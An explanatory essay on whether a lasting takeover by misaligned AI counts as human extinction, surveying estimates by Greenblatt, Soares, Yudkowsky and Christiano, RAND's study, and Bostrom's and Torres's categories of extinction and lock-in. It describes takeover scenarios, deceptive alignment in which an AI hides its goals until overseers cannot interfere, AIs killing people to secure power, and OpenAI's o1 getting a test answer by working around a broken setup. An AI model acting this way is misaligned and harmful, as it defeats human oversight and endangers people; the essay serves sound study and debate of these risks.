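# Whether a lasting takeover by misaligned AI counts as extinction, and how it could lock in bad values

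## What do takeover, extinction, existential catastrophe and lock-in mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control of the world from humans. Writers on catastrophic risk usually place it beside nuclear war and engineered pandemics as a way humanity could end. Unlike a war or a pandemic, an AI in control may keep running, building and spreading for a very long time, with or without people. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a lasting takeover is extinction, how bad it would be, and whether the values of the system in charge would ever change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that many of the proposed scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

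Suppose an AI system takes control of every army, power grid and chip factory on Earth. Most people die in the process, but about 40,000 survive. The AI keeps them on a coastal reserve with clean water, food and medicine, perhaps because it cares about them slightly and keeping them alive takes few resources. Outside the reserve, machines build more machines. Within a century, their factories cover Mercury and have begun to spread into the asteroid belt, all to serve a goal that no human chose.

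In this scenario, billions of people have died, but humanity is not extinct, because people on the reserve still have children. Civilisation has not collapsed either, if civilisation means organised intelligence and industry, because the solar system now has more of both than ever. The people on the reserve have no say in anything beyond the fence, and their descendants will have none while the machines rule. Most of what people could have made of the solar system will never happen. Each of these losses has its own name, and much of the disagreement about AI takeover comes from mixing up the names.

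### Misaligned AI, takeover and disempowerment

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. People also use the word loosely for any AI that behaves badly, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several meanings that researchers tend to mix. The meaning that matters for takeover is a system that "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". This includes a system that steers events, over many steps, towards an outcome nobody wanted, but not a chatbot that gets a date wrong. Researchers who worry about takeover add that such a system, if it were smarter than its overseers, would have a reason to hide its real objective until the overseers could no longer interfere. These researchers call this deceptive alignment.

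Misalignment is also different from misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any task a person can. If the AGI has the wrong goals, it may disempower humanity. If it faithfully pursues human goals, whoever controls it gains unparalleled power, and those people may be thoughtless or malicious. The reserve is a catastrophe of misalignment, while a dictator with an obedient army of machines is a catastrophe of misuse, even if his rule is permanent.

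In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. He excludes cases where the AIs gain that power through payments or trades with humans and largely keep their side of the bargain. He also excludes cases where another human group controls the AIs, or where digital post-humans, such as computer emulations of human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

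Under these conditions, an AI that captures one country while strong human governments hold the rest has not taken over, because it lacks effectively all power. Suppose humanity sold AI systems the asteroid belt, and eventually nearly everything else, in return for cures and long life, and the AIs delivered. Humans would have little power left, but Greenblatt would not call that a takeover, because they would have traded it away on terms the AIs honoured. He would call it one if the AIs took the payment and broke their promise. If a general seizes the capital with AI soldiers, that is a human coup because the soldiers obey him.

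Disempowered humans are alive but have no meaningful influence over the course of civilisation. A takeover would do this to any humans who survived it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what each means and what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. On Greenblatt's definition, disempowerment follows almost directly from takeover, since if AIs hold effectively all the power, humans hold effectively none. Takeover follows much less readily from disempowerment, because humans could lose power without AIs seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen. People hand over one decision after another because automated systems do the job better. Each handover is reasonable, but the institutions through which people could challenge or reverse the arrangement slowly stop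 working.

Sienicki and Sienicki also set a demanding test for calling the loss permanent. Humans must lose both their influence and, for good, any realistic means of getting it back. Their wealth and numbers don't matter. On this test, eight billion prosperous people with the whole Earth to themselves may be just as disempowered as the forty thousand people on the coast if machines make every decision beyond the atmosphere.

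### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, and that if it left a few survivors too scattered to reproduce, humans would not be extinct until the last of them died.

The hard cases depend on what counts as a living human. Sienicki and Sienicki count members of *Homo sapiens*, while Greenblatt counts, roughly, persons. According to his footnotes, people who agree to have their brains scanned and run as software have not died, but people scanned against their will have, unless they would accept it on reflection. People also count as dead if the AI rewires their brains without consent so that they adore it. For extinction, the takeover must cause every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. The two definitions can therefore disagree. If the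 last humans all freely chose to become software, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but Greenblatt would not call it extinction. If the AI rewired everyone on the reserve against their will into contented worshippers, the species would survive, but Greenblatt would count its members as dead. These cases are unlikely, but they can change an estimate of the chance of extinction, so it helps to know which definition the estimate uses.

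An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had, though there are competing definitions, which Greaves surveys in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Extinction is only one possible example. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes fixed: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form. The last of these looks most like the reserve, but it counts as an existential catastrophe only if the terrible form is permanent.

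### Lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the definition of lock-in that the philosopher William MacAskill calls the best he knows. Under this definition, an important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards.

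In the year before an AI takeover, a well-informed observer predicting what the solar system's matter will be used for would have to divide her probability among many answers, from cities to nature reserves to nothing at all. Some time afterwards, she might be nearly certain that it will be used for whatever the AI is after. If so, the use of that matter became locked in at some point between the two. For this observer, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine a forecaster who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as chance. They choose her so that the probabilities are neither mere opinion nor the view of a being that knows everything. Since we don't know exactly what she would predict, we can be unsure whether something is locked in. Someone who says that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable is giving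 even odds that the forecaster would be confident it will last.

Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition, and the three of them give it as an example. It settles whether there will be humans in a million years, which was uncertain before. The definition doesn't require the outcome to be bad. A society might lock in basic human rights, and some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever taking hold.

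Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about global value lock-in. This happens when powerful actors, who might previously have come to adopt many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it. People without power could still hold any values without weakening the lock-in. Finnveden et al. use "lock-in" for anything that holds for at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the future is, even if, for example, an encounter with aliens ends it after a billion years.

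Takeover and value lock-in can each happen without the other. An AI could take over but keep changing its aims, so that no values were locked in. A dictator with obedient machines could lock in his own values without any misaligned AI. Whether an AI in control could keep its aims stable, by copying itself exactly and checking its successors, is a technical question.

Ord describes lock-in differently, as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This is closer to ordinary speech, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid it because it depends on who is supposed to be doing the changing. Change is impossible for the people on the reserve, but the AI could open the fence and hand over the factories tomorrow. It never will, because its aims give it no reason to. Deciding whether change is possible therefore requires settling which beings count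 and what options each of them really has, which is hardest for a being designed to dislike certain changes. Defining lock-in by a forecast avoids this problem, since the observer needs to know only what the AI will do. MacAskill makes the same complaint in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that cases in which those in power could change course but won't are among the central ones the term ought to cover.

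A third approach equates lock-in with stability. *What is lock-in*, a working paper from the group Formation Research, calls a feature locked in if it stays the same, within set error bounds, over a long period. This makes lock-in easy to measure, but it also counts the Great Wall of China as locked in. It also misses cases in which one event determines the final outcome even though everything in between keeps changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after someone builds a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The dominant country's government might later change beyond recognition, but the long-run outcome could still depend on which country became dominant.

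The forecasting definition has its own problems. MacAskill observes that there is no clear point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or its fall "significant", so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary cases in which history depends on what came before. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected so much. An observer could predict both equally well, though most people would think far worse of the first.

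### Four outcomes of a takeover

The possible aftermaths of a takeover can be grouped by whether any humans survive and whether the AI persists. The AI persists, making the takeover a lasting one, if it or successors that share its goals keep running and stay in control.

| | The AI persists | The AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Some humans survive** | *The reserve.* People live behind a fence while the AI's factories spread through the solar system. | *The recovery.* The AI rules for thirty years, its machines wear out faster than it can replace them, and the survivors rebuild. |
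| **All humans die** | *Machines alone.* The AI's industry boils the oceans, the last people die, and the factories carry on. | *The empty Earth.* The AI releases a plague to secure its hold, kills everyone, and breaks down when the power stations do. |

Both outcomes in the bottom row are human extinction, and both in the left-hand column are lasting takeovers. Only "machines alone" is both, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they treat the two terms as equivalent. The grid leaves out failed takeover attempts, although Greenblatt warns that these could also kill a great many people.

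An AI able to defeat humanity could still fail to keep itself running afterwards, which would leave the Earth empty. Killing people and running an industrial economy are different tasks, and an AI could be good enough at the first while still depending on human workers for the second. Greenblatt also expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. So the AIs with the strongest motive to release a plague may be among those least able to manage without people afterwards. This is speculation, but it makes the empty Earth case worth considering.

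The grid does not fit well with a case in which the aims of the AI's successors slowly change. Machines would still rule and the world would not be empty, but the original aims would no longer guide them. This civilisation belongs on the left if the question is whether Earth has a civilisation, but on neither side if the question is whether the takeover has lasted.

When the AI fails, it leaves behind a world that is either recovering or empty of people, and another civilisation may eventually take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans die out but most other mammals survive, another species will in time build a civilisation, since Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Even if higher intelligence never evolves here again, he puts the chance that aliens eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. These are one philosopher's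 guesses, and we know of no other technological species to check them against. An AI that keeps control of the planet, by contrast, could stop any new species on Earth from becoming a rival, and arriving aliens would find the planet occupied.

AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* similarly contrasts AI takeover with other disasters. A pandemic or a nuclear war might kill billions, but it would probably leave part of civilisation alive to recover, whereas an AI in control keeps reshaping the world for its own ends. The article also claims that permanent control is inherent in any takeover an AI carries out for long-term purposes. That claim is too strong, because long-term purposes give a system a reason to keep control, but whether it can do so depends on its competence, its rivals and how stable its aims are.

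A lasting takeover leaves a civilisation in place, probably a growing one, but with the wrong aims. To call that bad for the long run, as MacAskill points out, one has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than the one humans would have built. Someone who regrets an empty Earth need only believe that a future with a civilisation would have been better than one without.

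## Would a misaligned AI that takes over kill everyone?

No AI has ever taken over, so answers to this question are guesses based on what an AI would gain by killing or sparing people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about AI since the 2000s, expect everyone to die. These predictions assume a takeover has happened, so they are not estimates of how likely one is.

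They agree that an AI with no concern at all for people would kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to have a little concern, or a reason to act as if it did, and about whether a little would be enough for it to spare people.

### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

Killing all humans is harder than killing most of them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could do it, which he described in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They studied whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or a changed climate, but not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society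 or the death of nearly everyone as extinction. If a disaster killed 99.99% of humanity, more than 800,000 people would remain, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team concluded that a nuclear war started by an AI would probably leave survivors. It could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, but thought both would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, get human help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running once society began to collapse. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI that lacked any one of these would fail.

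The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombs killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, about 0.01%, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means, however slowly.

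The Rotterdam example is good evidence that taking control can require few deaths, but poor evidence about what a ruler does next, since the occupiers had uses for a living Dutch population and an AI might have none. The reply is right that the RAND study gives little reason for reassurance about life after a takeover. An AI with effectively all power would already control the physical systems and would have much less need to hide. It might also cause extinction without aiming to, since people could die as a side effect of something else it was doing.

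### Three causes of death

Greenblatt thinks people could die from the takeover itself, from the industrial growth that follows, or because killing them would serve the AI's goals.

Greenblatt is least sure how many people the takeover would kill, which could be most of humanity or almost no one. Killing people might make the takeover more likely to succeed or make power easier to keep afterwards, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks such killing is by far the most likely route to extinction. The commenter argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity collectively would have to worry about humans countering it and, unlike the leader of a human coup, would not need anyone left to rule. Greenblatt answers that coups kill surprisingly few people, even in countries that depend on minerals, where rulers need few citizens.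 He adds that mass killing provokes resistance, that an AI might do better by gaining power gradually, and that it might need human allies for a while. He does think a larger number of rogue AIs makes mass death more likely, since only one of them has to be in a position where killing helps.

Industrial growth is the largest source of extinction risk in his estimate. If the AI or its successors built factories as fast as they could, they might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, which would kill people as a side effect.

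The AI might also have goals that concern humans specifically, because humans figure so heavily in its training. It might want to change people without their consent, so deeply that Greenblatt would count them as dead. He thinks this unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

### What would it cost to spare people?

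The AI could run its factories at full speed until it can build shelters, move everyone into them, and then continue expanding, pausing where necessary so that nobody dies before reaching shelter. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose some resources during the delay because the universe is expanding, which keeps moving distant galaxies beyond the reach of any probe it could send. Greenblatt puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of all the resources the AI would eventually have.

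Keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI more, because more of its growth would have to happen in space. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, he estimates that delay at under three years and probably under one, and still puts the loss at around a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning software copies of their brains, might reduce that to a trillionth. Nearly all of the loss would come at the start. Once the AI had spread, giving humanity a whole star would take less than one part in a hundred billion billion of all galactic resources.

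So a very weak motive to keep people alive could be enough for them to survive the AI's expansion, though perhaps only in a shelter on a dead planet. Such a motive would protect them much less during the takeover, when the AI could still lose everything, or if the AI strongly wanted to do something else to them.

Greenblatt gives two reasons why the AI might have a motive to spare people. Its goals might give slight weight to their survival. Or someone else who cares about people, such as aliens the AI expects to meet, might reward it for sparing them.

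He also lists cases in which a weak motive would fail. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it valued, though an impatient AI would also gain less from taking over and be readier to accept a deal with humans. Several AIs might be racing each other for resources, so that any one that stopped to build shelters would lose a large share to the rest. Or the AI might never act on the motive. People and organisations are bad at looking after very small priorities unrelated to their main work, and a very capable AI might be too.

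### Greenblatt's arithmetic

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to keep people alive, and gives a 20% chance that one of the failures above makes that motive useless. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives 68%, or about 70%, as the chance that such a motive exists and is enough.

He then lowers the probability of these failures from 20% to about 15%, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive, which would override most of them. By a much stronger motive he means one to which the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources. He also makes a small adjustment because some AIs might not want to expand rapidly at all. This leaves him with about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

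| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Strictly, one shouldn't add the three figures, because people can go extinct only once, but treating them as independent lowers the total only to about 22 or 23%.

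To estimate deaths, he supposes that everyone dies in the 25% of cases that end in extinction, and that about 35% of people die on average in the other 75%. The expected share of people who die is then 25% + 75% × 35%, or about 51%. This is an average over outcomes that range from the AI killing nobody to killing everyone, not a forecast that four billion people will die.

These figures are all one person's guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The result depends mostly on his starting estimate of an 85% chance that the AI would care at least a little about humans, for any reason. A commenter who shared many of his intuitions could not put that chance above 10 to 15%. Replacing 85% with 12% in the same calculation gives about a 90% chance that expansion kills most people.

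Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies in that case, which implies about a one in three chance that a takeover causes extinction. He later edited the comment to lower the first estimate to about 20%.

### Why Soares and Yudkowsky expect everyone to die

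Soares wrote that essay for people who think an AI might leave humanity alone because it has no particular reason to attack. He assumes an AI wholly indifferent to people, and quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." He argues that living things contain energy, and burning them would let the AI do whatever it was doing slightly faster. It could mine asteroids and use up the Earth as well. If it wrapped the Sun in solar collectors, people would freeze without it ever touching them.

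Soares adds that humans who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that could seriously rival the first. The first AI might find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever. Soares also does not expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and an AI that could rearrange matter well enough could use a person's matter to make a better trading partner. Many of the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An AI could keep humans for the same reason, but Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

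Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues against the hope that a large solar system makes the Earth not worth taking. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers less than half a billionth of the sky, so an AI that left a gap for it in a shell of solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77, which is about the same fraction of his fortune of about $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he will not send $77 to a stranger who asks. Likewise, the AI would need a reason to spare the Earth, however little energy it would lose by doing so.

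Humanity might not be able to trade for its sunlight, because the AI might get more from $77 worth of sunlight than humans could ever offer in return. People sometimes argue that trade would work, because in economics even a less productive country gains from it. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps extra buns for some of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the calculation assumes that both workforces go on existing, and Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land.

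The argument depends on an AI that would use all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky thinks companies will build one because easygoing systems are less useful and so less profitable. He points to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model. During one security test, o1 found that the program it was supposed to attack had failed to start, and it got the answer another way. Working around a broken test is far less extreme than trying to capture all the Sun's energy. But a developer would probably replace a system that sought only enough power for its needs from a single solar panel, so a few AIs with modest goals would not be enough to remove the concern.

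Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is refuting only the claim that the size of the solar system will save us. He also gives a reason to think that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He and Greenblatt agree that keeping people alive would take relatively few resources, and that whether it happens depends almost entirely on whether the AI has a motive to do it.

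Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a critical review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they hold that any laboratory or country that builds a superintelligence dooms everyone. The book's title combines a claim about takeover with a claim about death, and someone could accept that any superintelligence built soon would take over but doubt that it would kill everyone. Greenblatt finds the second claim implausible.

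### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares under the essay. He thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, not 99%, and complained that the essay did a bad job of explaining why the chance was as high as 50% rather than 1%. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He argued that the energy in living things is negligible compared with what the AI would lose through delay, and that a powerful AI could keep humans from ever becoming a threat using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the *But why would the AI kill us?* discussion added that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

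If so little is at stake, Christiano argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources gained by killing people. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income, or about $100 a year, on things it barely cares about. People protect landscapes they will never visit and show respect to gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Preferences form in messy ways, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that a system would not care at all about the civilisation that made it. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI would care slightly to 50%, but not to 10%.

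Christiano thought humans were more likely to die for other reasons than from AIs' indifference. He considered war between AIs the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. The warring AIs might have to grow fast or seize what humans have, because even a few days' lead could decide who ends up with most of the resources. Weak AIs might kill many people because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. Some AIs might also have particular plans for the Earth, be in a hurry, or dislike humans.

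Soares replied that he had not thought much about these details and had meant only to explain why an indifferent AI would be deadly. He did not expect long wars between AIs, since he thought a single system could quickly gain a decisive lead. He agreed that people might survive in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, but thought this mattered little compared with the loss of everything else humanity could have done. Another participant objected that most people care more about whether their families will live than about distant galaxies, and said that telling such people death is nearly certain would mislead them if it isn't.

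### Does caring slightly mean spending slightly?

Christiano and Greenblatt both assume that an AI that cares slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes disputed this inference. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend nothing on them if it always had a better use for the next bit of matter. A billionth of all reachable galaxies may also be a whole galaxy, which is an enormous amount to give up for one planet.

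The reader who doubted that AIs would care offers an example in which an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and values each star it can use at 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then lose it eight billion points, the same as losing eight million stars. A galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion stars, so if sparing the Earth meant losing one galaxy, the AI would lose a hundred trillion points, and it would let everyone die instead. It would spare them only if it valued each person at more than twelve stars. If a billion galaxies are within reach, even the trillionth that Greenblatt suggests for uploads comes to a hundred million stars, and this AI would refuse that too.

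Suppose instead that the AI will use up to a billionth of whatever it has to keep people alive. It would then give up the resources needed whether it had one solar system or a billion galaxies. Greenblatt replied that this is what he means by slight caring, and that the fruit buyer has what he would call a slight preference. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to keep humans. But people don't care only about that, and even those with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or wipe out an alien species that would take few resources to leave alone.

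His critics answered that this describes humans, and perhaps parliaments, better than it describes systems trained by trial and error to get results. One called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring how large a quantity is. Another roughly estimated how much computation an AI would give up by leaving matter to people. If the AI could compute near the physical limits, sparing one person and the mass needed to support them for one second would mean giving up as much computation as all of today's computers could do in three billion years.

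The critics are right that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Greenblatt's argument requires AIs to care in a particular way, by respecting beings who already exist whatever else the same matter could be used for. Humans show that minds can care like this, but they are only one example, and nobody has observed a system choosing between people and galaxies. It would be a mistake to assume that any AI that cares a little would build the shelters.

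An AI willing to spend the billionth might still spend it on something other than the people who now exist. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans. He expects it to build an improved imitation, much as people who set out to preserve nature might end up redesigning it to suit their own taste. *Niceness is unnatural* supports him, arguing that many details of human kindness could have been otherwise, and that a very different mind would fill them in its own way and arrive at something we wouldn't recognise as kind. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a child's wish for a pet, which a plush toy can satisfy. Another asked why, if small motives count, the AI wouldn't act on a small motive to make the Earth beautiful or its economy larger, with nobody left on it. Greenblatt replied that his estimate for active wishes to kill included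 such motives, and that the AI could keep people alive elsewhere using few resources, whatever it did to the planet.

Present-day language models are the nearest thing to direct evidence, but people disagree about what they show. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, someone asked why models that seem to care about people more than a little didn't count against Soares's view. Soares replied that a system can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself, and that a model which did care would probably care about things that accompany human welfare in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. The questioner answered that developers train these models further after they have learned to predict text, and that a lasting tendency to produce some kinds of answer over others is a sort of valuing. Good behaviour in conversation makes it more plausible that a model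 has some concern for people, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system would behave once it no longer depended on anyone's approval.

### Could someone else pay to keep people alive?

Greenblatt relies more on trade than on kindness. An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep humans, or recordings of their brains, in case the aliens valued them. He includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. A powerful civilisation might also run simulations of AIs that believe they have just won control of a planet, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that suspected it was in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. These arguments only work if somebody with power cares about human survival and the AI takes that possibility seriously before it is too late for the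 humans.

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought that trade with aliens was unlikely to save people from something like death, and would have put the chance below 1% if not for doubts about their own reasoning. The commenter argued that some aliens might pay for a free and living humanity, but others might prefer a perfect frozen copy or a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know its customers would therefore do well to store people digitally, since it could rebuild them later. Greenblatt replied that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources than scanning them, and that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something most humans consider as bad as death.

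When pressed on the numbers, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would lead them to do so, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions were sure to hold, the chance of at least one would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But the conditions may not hold, and Greenblatt agreed that the two chances are linked, because both depend on how naturally minds come to care about weaker beings. The 85% therefore looks too high even on his own later figures.

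He had already become less optimistic. In the same comment he raised his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% covers expansion alone, as his original 15% did, then adding the other two causes brings the total to about one in three, the same as his first estimate under Soares's essay.

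## Is it extinction if the AI carries on after humans?

Suppose a takeover kills everyone, and the AI's factories keep spreading through the solar system. Most people would call that human extinction. Some philosophers who have written a lot about extinction define it so that this wouldn't count, because they care about the survival of something other than a biological species.

At least three things could die out. One is *Homo sapiens*. Another is intelligent life that began on Earth, which includes people, anything they might turn themselves into, and usually any thinking machines they build. A third is the line of beings that carry on what humans value, such as friendship, curiosity or music.

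When the last person dies, *Homo sapiens* is extinct. Intelligent life from Earth survives, since the AI is intelligent, came from Earth, and now controls the solar system. Whether anyone carries on what humans valued depends on the AI. Its successors would arguably inherit part of what people cared about if they were curious about the universe, enjoyed each other's company and made something like music, but they would inherit nothing if they turned Mercury into a computer for calculating digits of pi. A misaligned AI has goals its developers would reject, which makes a full inheritance unlikely. But an AI that learned from human writing might pick up some of what humans care about and still have values that are badly wrong overall. Whether the lives of such beings would be worth anything is a separate question.

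### Bostrom's two places for a misaligned superintelligence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the worst disasters into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of greatly enhanced beings that we might one day become. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves until the things we value have disappeared or almost disappeared.

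Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In the bang, its makers mistakenly give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, it is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. In the shriek, which he calls "flawed superintelligence", it takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers mistakenly gave it.

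Bostrom doesn't explain why he separates the two entries, and both could describe the same machine. The giant calculator fits well as a shriek, because it has taken over and is carrying out a faulty goal. It fits less well as a bang, because a bang requires intelligent life from Earth to die out, and the calculator came from Earth and is still working on its problem. It could still be a bang if only people count as intelligent life, or if a calculator is too narrow to qualify. Being a machine wouldn't be enough to disqualify it, since Bostrom's first example of a shriek is an uploaded human mind that makes itself far more intelligent than everyone else, seizes power and stops anyone else from uploading. He calls the result a posthuman world, so his idea of posthumanity includes minds that aren't biological.

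Bostrom comes closest to a rule in a footnote about a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, as the AI does to the people on the reserve. He writes that this outcome is a shriek unless the machine is so limited that it doesn't itself count as "some form of posthumanity". The footnote calls the alternative a "whimper", but it belongs to his list of crunches and describes a crunch. If the same rule applies to an AI that kills everyone, the outcome is a bang when the machine is too crude to count as posthumanity, and a shriek otherwise. But Bostrom also defines posthumanity as something we might become, and humans don't become the calculator.

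Another footnote, attached to his discussion of shrieks rather than bangs, suggests that he leaned towards calling it a shriek. In it he mentions the popular idea that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate us in an ordinary war, which he thinks extremely unlikely.

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, removed much of this ambiguity. It defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life and renames the four groups human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Human extinction now means that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out before it reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right. One of his examples is a future with enormous wealth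 but nobody to enjoy it, because machines that are not conscious have replaced biological minds.

Under these definitions, an AI that kills every human and then reaches technological maturity has not caused human extinction. The outcome is a flawed realisation, because humanity, as defined, has reached maturity even though no humans are left.

The label also depends on how well the machines do afterwards. If they stall permanently at roughly today's level of technology, the outcome is permanent stagnation. If their power stations fail after thirty years and they stop, the outcome is human extinction, dated from the day the machines stopped rather than the day the last person died. This is consistent, since Bostrom explains how he is using the word and his subject is the very long run. But anyone who takes "human extinction" in his list to mean that no people are left will misread him.

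### Extinction with and without successors

The philosopher Émile Torres has written a history of the idea of human extinction and distinguishes more kinds of it than anyone else. In Salon (2023), Torres counts at least six and picks out three as important for debates about the technological future:

- *Terminal extinction*: our species dies out and never returns, like the dinosaurs and the dodo.
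- *Final extinction*: our species dies out in that way and leaves no successors to take its place.
- *Normative extinction*: we do have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that successors ought to have.

If the AI kills everyone and then breaks down, the extinction is both terminal and final. If the machines keep running, it is still terminal, but it is final only if they don't count as our successors. People who picture the same machines may therefore classify the extinction differently. Those who don't accept the machines as successors will call it final, while those who do, but think the machines lack anything that matters, will call it normative.

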